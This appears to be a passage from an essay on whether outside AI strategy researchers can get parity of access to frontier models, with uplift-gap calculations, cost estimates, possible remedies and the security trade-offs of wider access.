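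Anthropic later narrowed this gap for most users with Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the two as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. A strategy researcher using Fable therefore had the same model as the Glasswing partners, except when a filter was triggered. The US government soon ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models, but Fable was back in use by August.

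On 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. The program has three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. An open application is fairer than an invitation, and a similar process could work for other fields. Strategy researchers would need a filter that is less sensitive to general discussions of biology and AI progress, rather than help with writing exploits.

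### What a delay would cost

Write U(T) for the uplift from the best internal model at time T. Outsiders who wait δ months for each model have an uplift of U(T − δ), so the gap between insiders and outsiders is:

Gap = U(T) / U(T − δ)

If uplift grows at a constant rate, the gap depends only on the length of the delay. For example, if uplift doubles every six months, a three-month delay always gives insiders 1.41 times (the square root of 2) as much uplift as outsiders. If growth speeds up, the same three-month delay covers more progress, so the gap widens.

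Nardo illustrates this with numbers from a model by AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, and marks the outsiders' figures for June 2028 as uncertain. The table adds the ratio for each delay.

| Date | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders' uplift, 3-month delay | Gap | Outsiders' uplift, 6-month delay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
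| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

With an uplift of 84, a year's work takes a little over four days. With an uplift of 9, it takes about 41.

These numbers come from a forecasting model and would be badly wrong if progress didn't accelerate so sharply. They also describe software research, so Nardo expects the table to overstate the gap for outsiders, who will often do work that AI speeds up less.

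This last point makes a large difference. Suppose AI can do only part of a strategy researcher's work, while the rest, such as interviewing officials or choosing a question, takes as long as before. If AI speeds up its part by the factors in the table, a three-month delay produces these gaps:

| Share of the work AI can do | Gap in February 2029 | Gap in May 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.3 | 20 |
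| 99% | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.05 |

The gap is smaller in May than in February, unless AI can do all the work. By May, AI does its part so quickly, even for outsiders, that almost all the remaining time is spent on work that only people can do.

A newer model may also do kinds of work that an older one can't. If insiders' AI could do 99% of the work in February and outsiders' AI only 95%, the gap would be 7 instead of 2.5. So the case for parity in strategy research depends more on whether the best models can take over tasks that public models still do badly than on how fast they work.

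Even a moderate gap could change what a funder should do. In the earlier subsidy example, paying the firm was cheaper once poor access cut an outsider's productivity below 62.5% of its normal level. A 2.5-fold gap would cut that productivity to 40%.

### Buying AI labour with philanthropic money

Nardo thinks philanthropists could pay for most of the AI labour outsiders need if developers sold their best models without a markup. Prices will probably rise, because stronger models use more compute and companies have other profitable uses for it. Nardo suggests that philanthropists protect themselves by investing in compute, or in assets whose value rises with its price.

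The whole strategy simulation would cost about $4,060 at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. It would cost $10,150 at the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview after the free credits, which was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A group with a grant could afford either.

A billion dollars would buy about 246,000 of these simulations at Fable's price. If each simulation produced one report, Forethought's nine researchers, each reading one a week, would need more than 500 years to read them all. Philanthropists could perhaps spend billions usefully on technical research, where a computer can check many of the results. In strategy research, though, a few million dollars would probably buy more AI labour than today's researchers could use well, unless AI systems also became good at judging each other's work.

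### Ways to close the gap

Nardo gave a list of possible remedies the working title "I can't think of good interventions for ensuring third-party model access". Nardo's main concern is that few of these remedies would last, because a company that grants access can later withdraw it.

Nardo's favourite option is for outsiders to persuade sympathetic employees to help them get access. Special access has usually come through individual employees or small teams, and a group whose work helps the company can ask for better models to do more of it. This approach is less promising for a group that wants to show the company is reckless. A group that depends on goodwill may also soften its criticism. Managers may promise sympathetic employees that access is coming and then not provide it.

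Outsiders could appeal to governments and the public at the same time. A government can compel a company to share a model, and Mythos has made it easier to explain why access matters. But officials can more easily see why a bank needs to fix its software than why a philosopher needs the best model to think about the next century. Companies could also refuse on security grounds, and outsiders would struggle to prove them wrong.

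Nardo also likes the idea of a written access policy that a company could change only openly. But the company might write a bad policy and stick to it, or exclude unusual groups to make its rules look impartial. An outside researcher could draft a template policy, but might ask for less than companies would have given. A new organisation could negotiate for many small groups at once, though Nardo thinks this may be excessive for now.

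Senior employees at AI companies told Nardo that outsiders should improve their security before asking for access. Nardo said in a reply to a commenter that this could waste a lot of money. Before Mythos, Nardo would have guessed that security would be the main obstacle. Instead, Anthropic chose organisations with critical software, and soon afterwards US export controls became the obstacle.

Outsiders could also trade something for access. They might buy a data centre and rent it only to a company that shared its best models. Nardo considers this the most durable option, but it would be very expensive, and regulation might stop the company from sharing the models as agreed. Withholding useful safety research until companies grant access could easily backfire, because a company might refuse and the research would go unused.

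Another proposal is to treat some outsiders almost as employees, giving them a company laptop and access to internal models. Nardo expects companies to cap the number of these outsiders at perhaps 5% of the workforce and to impose strict confidentiality agreements. The most ambitious proposal would let the public use any model that a company's staff can use. Nardo thinks this would be much harder to achieve and might increase misuse.

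For strategy researchers, a published access policy seems the best first step. It requires few resources, and it could name their work as a valid reason for access. Without one, access is most likely to go to people who already have friends at the company. If all this fails, Nardo thinks their best fallback is a job at a developer, though they would then face the limits on publication that Brundage left OpenAI to escape.

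### Revenue, security and a possible slowdown

One commenter doubted that companies would keep their best models to themselves, arguing that they need new models to keep their revenue growing. Nardo replied that they might grow by finding more customers for existing models, or raise money by showing investors private demonstrations. Another commenter suggested that companies could sell smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger, unreleased model.

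These replies show that a company could withhold a model, but Anthropic's compute contracts make that look expensive. A company that owes billions of dollars a month has a strong reason to sell the best product it safely can. Delays and filters are therefore more likely than permanent secrecy, at least until the company can earn more by using a model for its own research than by selling access to it.

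Wider access also creates security risks, which grow with the number of people who get it. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees with access and adds 50 strategy researchers. If every account is equally easy to compromise, the expected number of compromised accounts rises by 1%. If the researchers' accounts are ten times as easy to compromise, it rises by 10%. Adding 1,000 outsiders with equally weak security would triple the number. This favours starting with a small group. Strategy researchers could also use the model through an API that keeps the filters on cyberattacks and weapons.

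Another commenter thought that ending public access could be a step towards an eventual pause in AI development, but agreed that safety organisations should keep their access. It is unclear whether restricting access would slow development. A company with fewer customers has less money for training, but it also has more spare compute to use its best model to build the next one. Nardo is asking for access for selected groups, and that would bring in too little revenue to change the pace of development much.

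A slowdown inside companies would do more to narrow the gap. If outside researchers could use a new model during the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants developers to wait before building on it, they might lose little or nothing from a three-month delay. Someone would still have to decide that the model was safe enough to share with them.

### Whether AI is good enough at work that is hard to check

The most serious doubt about parity in model access for strategy researchers is that better models may not help them much. Developers can train a model on coding problems because a computer can test the answers, but a computer can't test an essay on who should control resources in space.

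Kirgis and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

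Two papers are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. The result is still a bad sign for strategy research, because machine learning experiments at least produce numbers that a reader can check. But a model that can't write a good paper alone can still be useful to Forethought's staff if it finds a mistake in a draft or suggests an overlooked scenario, even if they have to throw away most of its ideas.

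The time a person spends checking a model's work limits how useful the model can be. Suppose an analysis takes a researcher ten hours by hand, and a model produces it almost instantly but the result takes four hours to check. If half of the model's attempts are good enough and the researcher redoes the rest, the average time is nine hours, which is only 1.1 times as fast as working without the model. With a better model that succeeds 80% of the time, the average falls to six hours, or 1.7 times as fast. Making either model ten times faster would barely change these averages, because almost all of the time goes to checking and redoing the work.

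Csaszar (2026), in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, reaches the related conclusion that AI can do business strategy if people make it verifiable, but not if a chief executive simply asks a chatbot for the company's next move. Strategy research on AI will be harder to verify, because many of its questions are about events that happen only once.

Forecasting could partly test whether the gap in model access is holding strategy researchers back. A developer could let Forethought put the same few hundred questions to the developer's best internal and best public models, then compare their scores as the outcomes became known. If the internal model did much better, that would be good evidence that the gap matters. If the scores were close, strategy researchers could stop worrying about early access and ask instead for fewer false alarms from the filters.
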